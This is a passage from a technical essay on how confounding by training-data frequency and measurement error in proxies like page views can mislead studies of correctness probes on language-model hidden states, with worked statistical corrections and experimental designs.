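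The formula holds for least squares even though correctness is a yes/no outcome, as long as the score rises linearly with frequency and its remaining noise is unrelated to correctness. It doesn't give an AUROC, and it doesn't carry over to logistic regression, where coefficients are on the log-odds scale and can change when a predictor is added, even without confounding.

A rough conversion to AUROC assumes that all the variables are normally distributed and that the model answers correctly when some underlying quantity passes a threshold; $\gamma$ is the correlation between frequency and that quantity. If $\rho = 0.7$, $\gamma = 0.6$ and the model correctly answers half of the questions with a given proxy value, a probe that detects only frequency would have an AUROC among those questions of about 0.56 when $\lambda$ is 0.8, 0.62 when it is 0.5, and 0.69 when the proxy is useless.

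### Why probes are especially exposed

The formula is most worrying when the predictor tracks the confound better than the proxy does. In the social sciences this is often unlikely, because the predictor, like the proxy, is a noisy questionnaire. A correctness probe, however, can combine thousands of dimensions, and training favours combinations that predict correctness. If frequency predicts correctness, training will tend to produce a good estimate of frequency.

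A probe can recover frequency from dimensions that each encode it weakly. Suppose 400 dimensions each have a correlation of only 0.1 with log frequency, and the rest of their variation is independent noise. The noise mostly cancels when the probe combines them, and the combination has a correlation of 0.90 with log frequency. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) shows the same effect in a regression that uses many noisy measurements of one quantity, where the bias from measurement error shrinks as measurements are added. Real dimensions share some of their noise, so their combination would have a lower correlation.

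Regressing the proxy out of the hidden states and retraining the probe doesn't solve the problem. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.5, half the variance in true frequency remains after the control, spread thinly over the 400 dimensions. A new probe can combine the residuals into an estimate that has a correlation of 0.82 with this remaining part. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the probe's correlation with correctness falls only from 0.54 to 0.35, even though it still detects nothing but frequency. Controlling for page views would do almost nothing among rarely mentioned subjects, where page views have a correlation of 0.10 with training counts, which implies a reliability of about 0.01. Human difficulty scores are also often a poor proxy for a model's difficulty.

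A simple check is to train a linear regression to predict log page views from the hidden states. The share of variance it explains on held-out questions is a lower limit on the reliability of page views, provided the hidden states carry no information about the errors in page views as a measure of frequency. The researcher could then treat the regression's output as a frequency-only score and compute its AUROC for correctness within page-view bands. If this is 0.62 and the correctness probe scores 0.64, there is little reason to think the probe detects anything besides frequency. The comparison may slightly understate what the probe detects, because features that predict page views may also carry some information about which facts the model has learned.

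### Why larger samples make false positives more likely

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. When they controlled instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation was still 0.33. Over 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, this false effect was statistically significant 92% of the time.

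They also calculated false-positive rates for weaker relationships. In the table, the predictor has no effect of its own, so a sound test would wrongly find one 5% of the time. The true confound has the listed correlation with both the true predictor and the outcome.

| Sample size | Correlation | Reliability 0.4 | Reliability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
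| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The rates rise down the table even though the confounding gets weaker. Adding more questions reduces random error but not the bias from a bad proxy, so the confidence interval narrows around the biased value and becomes more likely to exclude zero.

Westfall and Yarkoni find that the false-positive rate usually peaks at reliabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 and falls at lower reliabilities. It falls because the predictor in their calculations is as unreliable as the proxy, which makes false effects harder to detect. In probe studies, a computer reads the probe's score exactly, so false positives keep becoming more common as the proxy gets worse.

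Miles, Schwartz and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect*, simulated 5,000 observations with a predictor that had no effect. Ordinary regression found an effect 64% of the time when the control had a reliability of 0.9, and almost always when it had a reliability of 0.7. Probe studies often have 5,000 questions or more. With $\rho = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, a study of 10,000 questions would produce a false positive about 94% of the time even if the proxy had a reliability of 0.95. With a reliability of 0.8, about 480 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of a false positive.

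A small p-value for a probe's contribution "after controlling for frequency" is therefore almost no evidence that the probe adds anything, unless the study accounts for the error in its proxy for frequency. Reporting effect sizes doesn't solve the problem. In another of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations, the average estimated partial correlation was 0.22 when the true value was 0.01.

### When the bias runs the other way

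In the cases so far, the proxy's errors have been random and the remainder has been too large. Kremers (2021), in *A general, simple, robust method to account for measurement error*, warns that measurement errors can push estimates up or down, even for variables that are measured perfectly. A probe's score is one of those variables, so the estimate for it can also be too small.

Errors in the proxy that correlate with the probe's score can reverse the bias. For example, page views may overstate how often the training text mentions film stars, and a probe may give questions about film stars high scores for other reasons. Controlling for page views would then subtract too much from those scores. Dalal and colleagues give a general formula for this case. If the proxy has a reliability of 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.7, a frequency-only probe gets a negative coefficient when the correlation between the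 proxy's errors and the score is above 0.35. The same bias would make a probe with a real signal look worse than it is.

Measurement errors in a control can also bias what remains if they are related to whether the model answers correctly. The model's own popularity rankings may have this problem, because a model may rank a subject too high when it has stored many facts about it.

When there are several confounds, controlling imperfectly for one can leave a negative association between a probe's score and correctness. Suppose frequency has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and 0.5 with correctness. Difficulty is unrelated to frequency and has a correlation of 0.4 with the score and −0.5 with correctness, so the probe wrongly gives harder questions higher scores. If the probe has no signal of its own, controlling exactly for frequency but using a difficulty proxy with a reliability of 0.5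 leaves the score with a coefficient of −0.18. A probe is unlikely to make this mistake on questions like those it was trained on, because training would have led it to score hard questions lower. The mistake is more plausible when a probe trained on trivia is tested on mathematics.

Grading mistakes can also shrink the remainder. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 open questions correctly, but the grader marks 20 of those answers wrong because the key lists only one phrasing. The 40 "wrong" answers are now half right answers. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.80 on correctly graded open questions, and the grading mistakes are random among the right answers, the graded AUROC is

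$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.80) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50) = 0.65$$

Yes-or-no questions rarely have this problem, so an equally good probe would still score 0.80 on them. A researcher might conclude that hidden states contain less knowledge about open questions. Comparing answers only within each answer type doesn't help, because the mistakes occur within each type.

Grading mistakes that differ between groups can also hide a difference between them. In an example from *How do causal assumptions work?*, a hospital program lowers the risk of newborn death by 0.3. If the records list the wrong program for some hospitals, and misclassify 5% of deaths in hospitals with the program and 10% elsewhere, the apparent reduction is only 0.09. Uneven grading can also make a probe look better, as it may have on ParaRel.

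### When an imperfect control still helps

Statisticians have long assumed that controlling for a badly measured confound is better than not controlling for it. Zhang and Lee (2024), in *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder*, prove this for a predictor with two values, under conditions that are fairly easy to interpret. Their theorem can be applied to a probe by splitting its scores into high and low at some cutoff and comparing the language model's success rates on the two groups of questions.

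The theorem requires that:

- questions about more frequent subjects are at least as likely to get a high score;
- among high-scoring questions, and also among low-scoring ones, the success rate never falls as true frequency rises;
- the proxy's errors are unrelated to the score and to correctness, once true frequency is fixed;
- the proxy tends to rise with true frequency, in a specific sense that covers true frequency plus normally distributed noise, true frequency sorted into bands, and a common/rare label that is right more often than chance;
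- frequency is the only confound, or the conditions hold within each combination of the others, and both high and low scores occur at every frequency.

Then the difference in success rates after controlling for the proxy lies between the uncontrolled difference and the difference under perfect control. The same is true of ratios and odds ratios.

For example, suppose a probe's only signal is whether a subject is common, and it gives a high score to 90% of common subjects and 10% of rare ones. With the success rates from the worked example, high-scoring questions have a success rate of 75% and low-scoring ones 35%, a difference of 40 points. Comparing them within the misrecorded bands reduces the difference only to 33 points, while perfect control would reduce it to zero.

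Under the theorem's conditions, the controlled difference is an upper limit on what the probe adds to frequency, so a null result is more informative than a positive one. If the difference is close to zero even with a poor proxy, a researcher can be fairly confident that the probe has little useful signal of its own, at least at that cutoff. A large difference, however, could still come mostly from frequency.

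The second condition is the most doubtful. Zhang and Lee re-examined earlier examples in which controlling for a cruder version of a confound made the bias worse, and found that every one violated this condition or the first. Success probably does rise with frequency for most factual questions, but it may not fall steadily with human difficulty, since models did best on some of the question types that people found hardest. Researchers can partly check the conditions by testing whether the share of high scores and the success rate at each score level also rise from one proxy band to the next. The theorem doesn't cover AUROC or the increment.

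### Correcting for a known reliability

A researcher who knows the proxy's reliability can correct the coefficient directly. Random error multiplies the proxy's correlations with other variables by $\sqrt{\lambda}$, so dividing by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ restores them:

$$\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{sy} - r_{sP}\,r_{Py}/\lambda}{1 - r_{sP}^2/\lambda}$$

Suppose the probe's score has a correlation of 0.50 with correctness and 0.542 with log page views, and log page views have a correlation of 0.465 with correctness. The ordinary regression gives

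$$\beta = \frac{0.50 - 0.542 \times 0.465}{1 - 0.542^2} \approx 0.35$$

If the reliability of log page views is 0.6, the corrected coefficient is

$$\beta_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.42}{1 - 0.49} \approx 0.16$$

This probe does have a signal of its own, but more than half of the uncorrected remainder was frequency.

The reliability has to come from somewhere. If two proxies are equally reliable and have unrelated errors, the correlation between them equals their reliability. If they are not equally reliable, a third variable that is related to both only through frequency can separate them, and the probe's score may serve:

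$$\lambda_1 = r_{12}\,\frac{r_{1s}}{r_{2s}}$$

The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. Page views and sitelinks both measure popularity on Wikipedia, so they probably overstate the training frequency of some of the same subjects. Their correlation would then be too high and the correction too small. A Wikipedia measure and a count from a separate collection of web text would be a better pair.

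Using both proxies in the regression also reduces the bias, even without any correction. If each has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, their average has a reliability of 0.75, and the coefficient in the example falls from 0.35 to 0.29, which is still nearly twice the true value.

### Other corrections and what they need

| Method | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Regression calibration | true frequency for a sample of questions, or a second measurement with independent random errors |
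| Simulation-extrapolation | the size of the proxy's errors and the right curve for extrapolating |
| Latent-variable model | several proxies with independent errors, or an assumed reliability |
| Multiple imputation | true frequency and careful grades for a sample, and a good model for predicting them |
| Augmented estimate | true frequency and careful grades for a random sample |
| Test using correctness as an instrument | a feature measured without error, such as the relation |

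**Regression calibration**, described in Keogh and Bartlett's *Measurement Error as a Missing Data Problem* (2019), replaces the proxy with the best prediction of the true value. A researcher might count mentions in the training text for 1,000 of 10,000 questions, then regress the true log count on log page views and the probe's score. They would use the fitted equation to predict the log count for the other 9,000 questions. Finally, they would regress correctness on the score and the predicted log counts.

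The equation that predicts frequency must include the probe's score as well as page views. A linear prediction from page views alone only rescales them, so the probe's coefficient doesn't change. In the example above, the best prediction of standardized frequency is 0.56 times the page-view proxy plus 0.40 times the score. The uncorrected regression leaves out the second term, so the score's coefficient also reflects frequency information that page views lack.

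Keogh and Bartlett note that the method is only approximate for logistic regression and that ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow because they ignore the uncertainty in the predictions. They recommend repeating both regressions in each bootstrap sample.

**Simulation-extrapolation**, or SIMEX, adds more random error to the proxy, records how the coefficient changes, and extrapolates back to a proxy with no error. In the example, the coefficient is 0.35 with the original error variance, 0.41 with twice as much and 0.43 with three times as much. A quadratic curve through these points gives 0.27 at zero error. The true value is 0.16, and the researcher recovers it only by fitting a ratio of two linear functions, as the regression formula implies. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, warn that SIMEX depends on choosing the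 right curve and that in most settings researchers don't know which curve is right.

**Latent-variable models** treat true frequency as an unobserved variable that influences every proxy, and estimate its effect together with the proxies' errors. Westfall and Yarkoni tried this approach on data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires, which were thought to share three traits. Ordinary regression found many behaviours that both versions of a trait seemed to predict separately, but the latent-variable model found almost none. The model must allow true frequency to be correlated with the probe's score, because assuming they are unrelated leaves the bias in place.

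Correcting for measurement error takes more data. Westfall and Yarkoni ran simulations to find how many observations a latent-variable model needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect when the predictor and the confound have a correlation of 0.7.

| True partial correlation | Perfect control variable | Reliability 0.8 | Reliability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80 | 180 | 1,200 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 400 | 2,300 |
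| 0.1 | 800 | 1,600 | tens of thousands |

**Multiple imputation** can correct errors in grades and frequency. The researcher checks a sample, uses it to model the true values, fills in plausible values for the unchecked questions several times, and combines the results. Shaw and Shepherd illustrate it with a study of 10,335 mothers and children in which a nurse had checked the records of 996 pairs. Only 57% of the children recorded as having asthma had it. For a probe study, the sample would need hand-graded answers and counts from the training text. Researchers could then compute the AUROC within frequency bands in each completed dataset, an analysis most of the other methods don't allow. A poor model for the missing values would bias the results.

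**The augmented estimate** that Kremers describes starts with a regression on the checked sample, which is unbiased but imprecise. The researcher then runs a regression on the error-prone measurements twice, once for the checked sample and once for all the data, and uses the difference to adjust the first estimate for the sample's peculiarities. This doesn't require a model of the errors. In one simulation, 400 of 4,000 yes/no outcomes were checked, and the chance of a recording mistake depended on the predictors. The uncorrected regression's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value at most 3.2% of the time, compared with about 95% for the augmented estimate. Grading mistakes that vary with answer type are the same kind of problem, so the augmented estimate is probably the best choice when a random sample of careful grades is available.

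**Using correctness as an instrument** doesn't require checked data or knowing the proxy's reliability. Miles and colleagues start by assuming that the predictor has no effect. In a probe study, the score and correctness would then be related only through frequency. Suppose we divide the score's covariance with correctness by the proxy's covariance with correctness within each group of questions, such as those about birthplaces. Random errors in the proxy change neither covariance, so the ratio should be the same in every group. If it differs, the probe may be picking up a signal other than frequency.

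In simulations with correctly specified models, the false-positive rate of these tests stayed between 4.5% and 5.3%, even at a reliability of 50%. But the tests assume that the probe's score rises with frequency at the same rate in every group. If the score rises faster for athletes than for films, that difference alone can make a test reject the hypothesis of no signal.

### How unreliable would the proxy have to be?

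When nobody knows the reliability, researchers can report how the answer depends on it. For the example with an uncorrected coefficient of 0.35, the results are:

| Assumed reliability | Corrected coefficient |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | −0.01 |

The coefficient reaches zero when

$$\lambda^* = \frac{r_{sP}\,r_{Py}}{r_{sy}} = \frac{0.542 \times 0.465}{0.50} \approx 0.50$$

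If the reliability of log page views is about 0.50, frequency explains all of the association that remains after the control. This break-even value takes three correlations to calculate, and any study that claims to have controlled for frequency could report it. A low value supports the probe's result, because frequency could then explain that result only if the proxy were very poor.

Westfall and Yarkoni tested whether a trait called honesty-humility predicted illegal drug use beyond five standard personality traits. The result was significant only if the questionnaires' reliability was at least 0.78. They estimated the actual reliability at 0.74 on average, so they considered the evidence weak at best. Two questionnaires measuring another trait, agreeableness, each seemed to predict drug use separately, but this result held only if their reliability was at least 0.92, and the estimates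 were 0.73 and 0.79.

Researchers have to measure a proxy's reliability on the same range of questions they use to test the probe. Suppose a proxy for frequency has a reliability of 0.8 over a full set of famous and obscure subjects. If a researcher tests the probe only on obscure subjects, whose true log frequency has a fifth of the variance, and the proxy's errors stay the same size, its reliability falls to 0.44.

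## When a control removes the model's knowledge along with the confound

An exact count of every mention in the training text would remove the bias from noisy proxies for frequency. It would not prevent over-control, in which adjusting for frequency also removes part of the signal the researcher wants to measure.

### The argument and its causal graph

1. Models answer questions about frequent facts correctly largely because they have stored those facts.
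2. A hidden state that registers whether the model has stored a fact will therefore correlate with the fact's frequency.
3. Regressing out frequency removes the shared part.
4. So a small remainder does not show that the probe detects only features of the question.

Whether frequency is a confound depends on what the probe detects. Rohrer (2018), in *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation*, explains how to draw causal assumptions as arrows, and treats a confound as a common cause of the two variables being compared. For a question-reading probe, whose score depends only on how frequent the subject seems from the question, the graph is

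$$\text{score} \leftarrow \text{frequency} \rightarrow \text{stored fact} \rightarrow \text{right answer}$$

Frequency is a common cause of the score and the right answer, and controlling for it correctly leaves nothing. For a knowledge-reading probe, whose score depends on whether the model has stored the fact, the graph has two parts:

$$\text{frequency} \rightarrow \text{stored fact} \qquad\qquad \text{score} \leftarrow \text{stored fact} \rightarrow \text{right answer}$$

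In this case, the stored fact is the common cause of the probe's signal and the model's correct answer, and frequency affects whether the model stored the fact. Controlling for frequency is then like testing a thermometer after controlling for the heater's setting. If the setting almost completely determines the room's temperature, a good thermometer will seem to add no information.

Textbooks warn against the related mistake of controlling for a mediator, a variable between cause and effect. *Regression and Causality* (Schomaker, 2020) shows that doing so blocks part of the effect. Frequency comes before the model stores a fact, not between storage and the answer, so controlling for it shrinks but does not block the signal of a probe that reads the model's knowledge. Controlling for the probability the model gives its answer is closer to the textbook mistake, because that probability comes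 after storage.

### Do frequent facts get stored?

The first premise is well supported as a general tendency, since accuracy rises steeply with the number of passages that mention both subject and answer. The support is weaker for subject mentions, which are easier to control for. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares models' knowledge of an entity's name with their knowledge of when it was founded. For obscure entities the scores were close, at 0.299 for names and 0.259 for years, but the gap widened for more prominent ones. Subject mentions therefore make a name familiar but don't always lead the model to store the particular fact, and the over-control argument depends on the fact being stored.

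The second premise follows from the first if hidden states reflect whether the model has stored a fact. But a hidden state that reflects only whether a name is familiar would also correlate with frequency, and such states exist. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) used a measure of how dispersed a model's activations are to separate famous athletes from obscure real ones, with scores of 0.971 to 1.000, where 0.5 is chance. Yet under the strictest marking, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave correct answers for none of the 42 well-known names, and the 11-billion-parameter model did so for 19.

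Familiarity signals do not always follow popularity closely. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) trained probes that separated real from invented names in every model family tested. The probes' scores had average rank correlations with popularity of 0.28 to 0.57 in models adapted to Polish, but at most 0.11 in Gemma 4 and Qwen 3. Controlling for popularity would remove almost nothing from the Gemma and Qwen probes, so over-control would be an unlikely explanation if one of them failed after that control.

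### How much a perfect control removes

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it has stored the fact and 10% when it has not. It answers 1,000 questions about common facts and 1,000 about rare ones, and a probe perfectly detects whether the model has stored each fact. The last four columns are AUROCs or differences between them.

| Common facts stored | Rare facts stored | Frequency alone | Probe, all questions | Increment | Probe within bands |
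|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.87 |
| 85% | 15% | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.66 |

The probe is equally good in every row, but its increment in the last is only 0.04 because frequency already identifies nearly all the stored facts. A probe that detected only frequency would have an increment of zero and an AUROC of 0.50 within bands in all three rows. So over-control can make a real signal look small, but it can remove the signal completely only if frequency determines exactly which facts the model has stored.

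Real data seem to fall at both ends of this range. In Cheang and colleagues' study of questions about people, page views alone predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of about 0.81, between the second and third rows. For the models Nishida and colleagues tested, the highest correlation between log mentions and accuracy was 0.24, equivalent to an AUROC of roughly 0.64. If a probe's signal disappeared after controlling for a count that weak, over-control could not be the main reason.

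Controlling for frequency also shrinks the score's regression coefficient. If frequency affects the score and the answer only through storage, the formula for a badly measured confound still applies, with storage replacing true frequency and frequency replacing the proxy. Suppose storage correlates 0.7 with the score and 0.6 with correctness, and frequency predicts half of the variance in storage. The coefficient is then 0.28, the same as for a frequency-only probe when the proxy has a reliability of 0.5. A researcher who finds 0.28 therefore can't tell from the regression whether it reflects frequency that the proxy missed or knowledge that frequency doesn't predict.

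### Who has to show what

When a probe fails a frequency control, the control may have removed the model's knowledge, or the probe may only have been estimating frequency from the question. Such an estimate would also predict correctness and disappear after the control, and a football fan could make one for Pelé without any access to the model. Since probes can succeed this way, the burden of proof is on whoever claims that a probe detects more than frequency. Otherwise no regression could count against that claim, because a large remaining effect would support it and a small one could always be blamed on over-control.

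The opposite claim, that a probe detects only the question, also needs evidence. To support it for the case in the last row of the table, a study would have to estimate the increment precisely enough to rule out 0.04.

Over-control is a much less convincing explanation for a probe's weaker results when the control is for question length rather than frequency. Rewording a question can double its length without changing what the model has stored, while repeating a fact a thousand times in the training text may well cause the model to store it. Length can still correlate with storage, because obscure people often take more words to identify than famous ones, so controlling for length may remove a little knowledge.

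Answer type is mostly safe to control for as well. A yes-or-no format raises the chance of a lucky guess without changing what the model knows. Controlling for whether the answer is a name or a date is less clearly safe, because texts state names more often than dates, and some of the difference in accuracy between them may come from what the model has stored. Comparing right and wrong answers within each type discards that difference but keeps all the differences in what the model has stored about questions of the same type.

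### Two models, and one model twice

If two models are trained on the same text from different random initial weights, model A may retain the fact that Pelé was born in Três Corações while model B does not. The question of where Pelé was born is the same for both models, as is every frequency count. When each model's questions are ranked by how likely the model is to answer correctly, a probe that relies only on the question should rank this one equally high for both models, whereas one that relies on the model's knowledge should rank it higher for A.

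One fact would prove little, so a researcher would need thousands that only one of the models retained, some of them retained by A and the rest by the other model. A might also have retained more about Pelé in general, and its probe could be responding to that. To check, the researcher can compare the two probes' scores on other questions about Pelé that both models get right. If A's scores are higher on those too, the difference on the birthplace question probably doesn't come from knowledge of his birthplace.

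Saved checkpoints of one model offer a similar test, because Gottesman and colleagues found that models sometimes forget facts between checkpoints. The number of times the model has read a forgotten fact can't fall from one checkpoint to the next. A probe that tracks frequency should therefore not score the fact lower at the later checkpoint, but a probe that tracks whether the model still stores it should.

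The second thought experiment compares one model before and after someone deletes a single fact from it. If the edit removes only Pelé's birthplace, the question of where he was born is as long as before, and Pelé is as famous. A question-reading probe should give that question the same score as before, but a knowledge-reading probe should give it a lower one. Neither probe's scores for other questions about Pelé should change.

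A real edit might damage the hidden states in general and lower the probe's score for that reason, so the researcher should also make an equally large edit that deletes an unrelated fact. Both edits must be in a layer before the one the probe reads, because later layers don't affect that hidden state. If the probe reads layer 16, deleting a fact at layer 20 would leave the score unchanged whatever the probe detects. An edit may also stop the model from stating an answer without removing the knowledge, in which case the score of a probe that detects knowledge should not change.

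### How people judge what they know

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since the 1960s. Someone who can't recall a name can often predict, better than chance, whether they will recognize it later. Psychologists call this a feeling of knowing. One explanation is that an internal monitor checks whether the memory exists, much as a computer can look up a file in a directory without opening it.

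Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, argues instead that people judge whether they know something by how much comes to mind when they try to remember it, whether or not it is right. In the first experiment, 30 students each saw 40 strings of four letters, one at a time. After an 18-second distraction, they reported the letters they could remember, then rated their chance of picking the string out of eight options. The average rating rose from 17.9 out of 100 when they reported no letters to 87.6 when they reported four. In 19 of 20 comparisons that held the number of correct letters fixed, ratings also rose with the number of wrong letters, although reporting more wrong letters went with worse recognition of the string.

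The ratings were still useful, because 89% of the reported letters were correct. In Koriat's model, a stronger memory brings more correct letters to mind and also makes recognition more likely, so judging by the number of letters usually works. But the ratings predicted recognition no better than the number of letters did. The average correlations were 0.34 for the ratings and 0.33 for the number of letters.

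Those figures also illustrate over-control. Ratings and letter counts had an average correlation of 0.78, so controlling for the counts would lower the ratings' correlation with recognition from 0.34 to roughly 0.14. The letters came from the students' own memories, so that drop would not show that the students were mostly judging how memorable each string looked.

Other experiments show that familiarity with a question can make people feel they know the answer when they don't. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on problems such as 23 × 27 and asked them to judge quickly whether they could retrieve each answer or would have to calculate it. They varied exposure to whole problems separately from exposure to their parts. The judgments followed exposure to the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. In *Cue Familiarity but not Target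 Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, Schwartz and Metcalfe found that showing people the cue beforehand raised their feeling-of-knowing judgments without improving recall. Recall improved when people generated the answer during study, but their judgments did not rise.

These explanations are compatible. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, propose that familiarity acts first, and that what comes to mind matters later, and only if the question seems familiar enough.

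Language models show something like the pattern Koriat found. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. On medical topics left out of training, one Qwen model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with its accuracy and at 0.94 with how strongly it favoured one option, right or wrong. It was often confident when it reliably chose the same wrong answer. How strongly the model favours an option is information about the model that doesn't show whether its answer is true.

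Researchers disagree about whether judging by cues like these counts as self-knowledge. Carruthers (2011), in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, argues that people have to interpret their own thoughts much as they interpret other people's, so relying on cues would be normal. Proust (2019) objects to defining a feeling of knowing as a judgment about one's own knowledge, because the definition would settle a question that needs research. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, are stricter and treat familiarity as a shortcut to rule out before crediting a language model with self-knowledge.

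For probes, where familiarity comes from matters more than what it is called. An estimate of Pelé's fame that anyone could make is question-side information, but a particular model's familiarity with him is model-side information, even if that model never stored his birthplace. The comparison between two models can detect either familiarity with Pelé or knowledge of his birthplace, while deleting the birthplace from a model tests for that fact itself.

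### Setting frequency by design

Experimenters can avoid much of the problem by setting how often each fact appears in a model's training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that the prevalence of a real fact is hard to estimate even with full access to the training data, and uses invented facts instead, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) invented 50 pairs of people, gave each pair four facts true of both and one constraint fact, and continued training three existing models on these facts. They varied a dose, from 0 to 1, that set how strongly training favoured one shared fact for one person and a competing fact for the other. They then measured how much the models' preference between the two people depended on which of these facts the question mentioned.

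| Model | Dose 0 | Dose 0.5 | Dose 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.028 | 0.131 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral 3 | 0.013 | 0.095 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

This is better evidence that frequency changes what a model stores than a correlation would be, because the people are fictional and the pairs mirror each other. But the effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama, so the same count can have very different effects in different models. Both facts were true of both people, so the preference was not knowledge of a truth. Frequent exposure strengthened an association that could lead to a wrong answer.

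Tong and colleagues did not train a probe or use correctness as the outcome. Adding a standard probe from the middle of the network would not work, because they trained only the last four blocks and the hidden states before those blocks would be the same at every dose.

*Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) comes closer to the necessary test. Suslov trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions and answers about some invented biographies and withheld others. A small neural network then used the hidden state at the last token of a question to predict whether the model had trained on the relevant biographies. In the basic version, it correctly classified 70% of questions about shown biographies, 75% about withheld ones and 53% about a mixture. Overall, it correctly classified 81% of yes-or-no questions but only 47% of questions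 that asked for a fact.

This result can't be due to fame, but it could be due to familiarity with the names, because Suslov withheld whole biographies, names included. The model also reliably answered 798 of the 800 test questions about the biographies it was shown, so there were almost no facts it had read but failed to learn. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reading a fact from the effect of storing it.

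The experiment by Park, Meyerson and colleagues has a similar gap. They trained a small Qwen model on half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, which raised its accuracy from about 1% to 52%. They then trained it on real trivia to judge whether it knew an answer, and its judgments about the fictional questions improved from 0.20 to 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is moderate. They conclude that familiarity with the cues can't explain the gain. But if the test included both halves, as the 52% accuracy suggests, the model could have succeeded by recognizing the questions it had trained on.

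A better design would vary how often a person is mentioned separately from how often the fact is stated, much as Reder and Ritter did with arithmetic problems. As in *The Future of Facts*, the training data would contain paraphrased statements of the facts and exclude the test questions. The researcher would train several copies of one model and randomly assign both frequencies in each, so that every fact is frequent in some copies and rare in others. A fixed probe, trained beforehand on other questions, could then score the same question in every copy.

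| Difference between copies | Probe detects only the question text | Probe detects a familiar name | Probe detects the stored fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| More passages name the person, none states the fact | no change | higher score | no change |
| More passages state the fact, and the model learns it | no change | higher score | higher score |
| Equal exposure, but only one copy learns the fact | no change | little change | higher score in that copy |

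The last row is the most important, because frequency is the same by design and there is nothing to regress out. If the probe scores the question higher in the copies that learned the fact, its signal isn't only frequency. If it doesn't, over-control can't be the explanation. The doses would have to be moderate, so that many facts are learned in some copies and missed in others at the same level of exposure. Training would also have to update the layers before the probe, and the researcher would have to check that it had not shifted the hidden states so much that the probe stopped working on ordinary questions.
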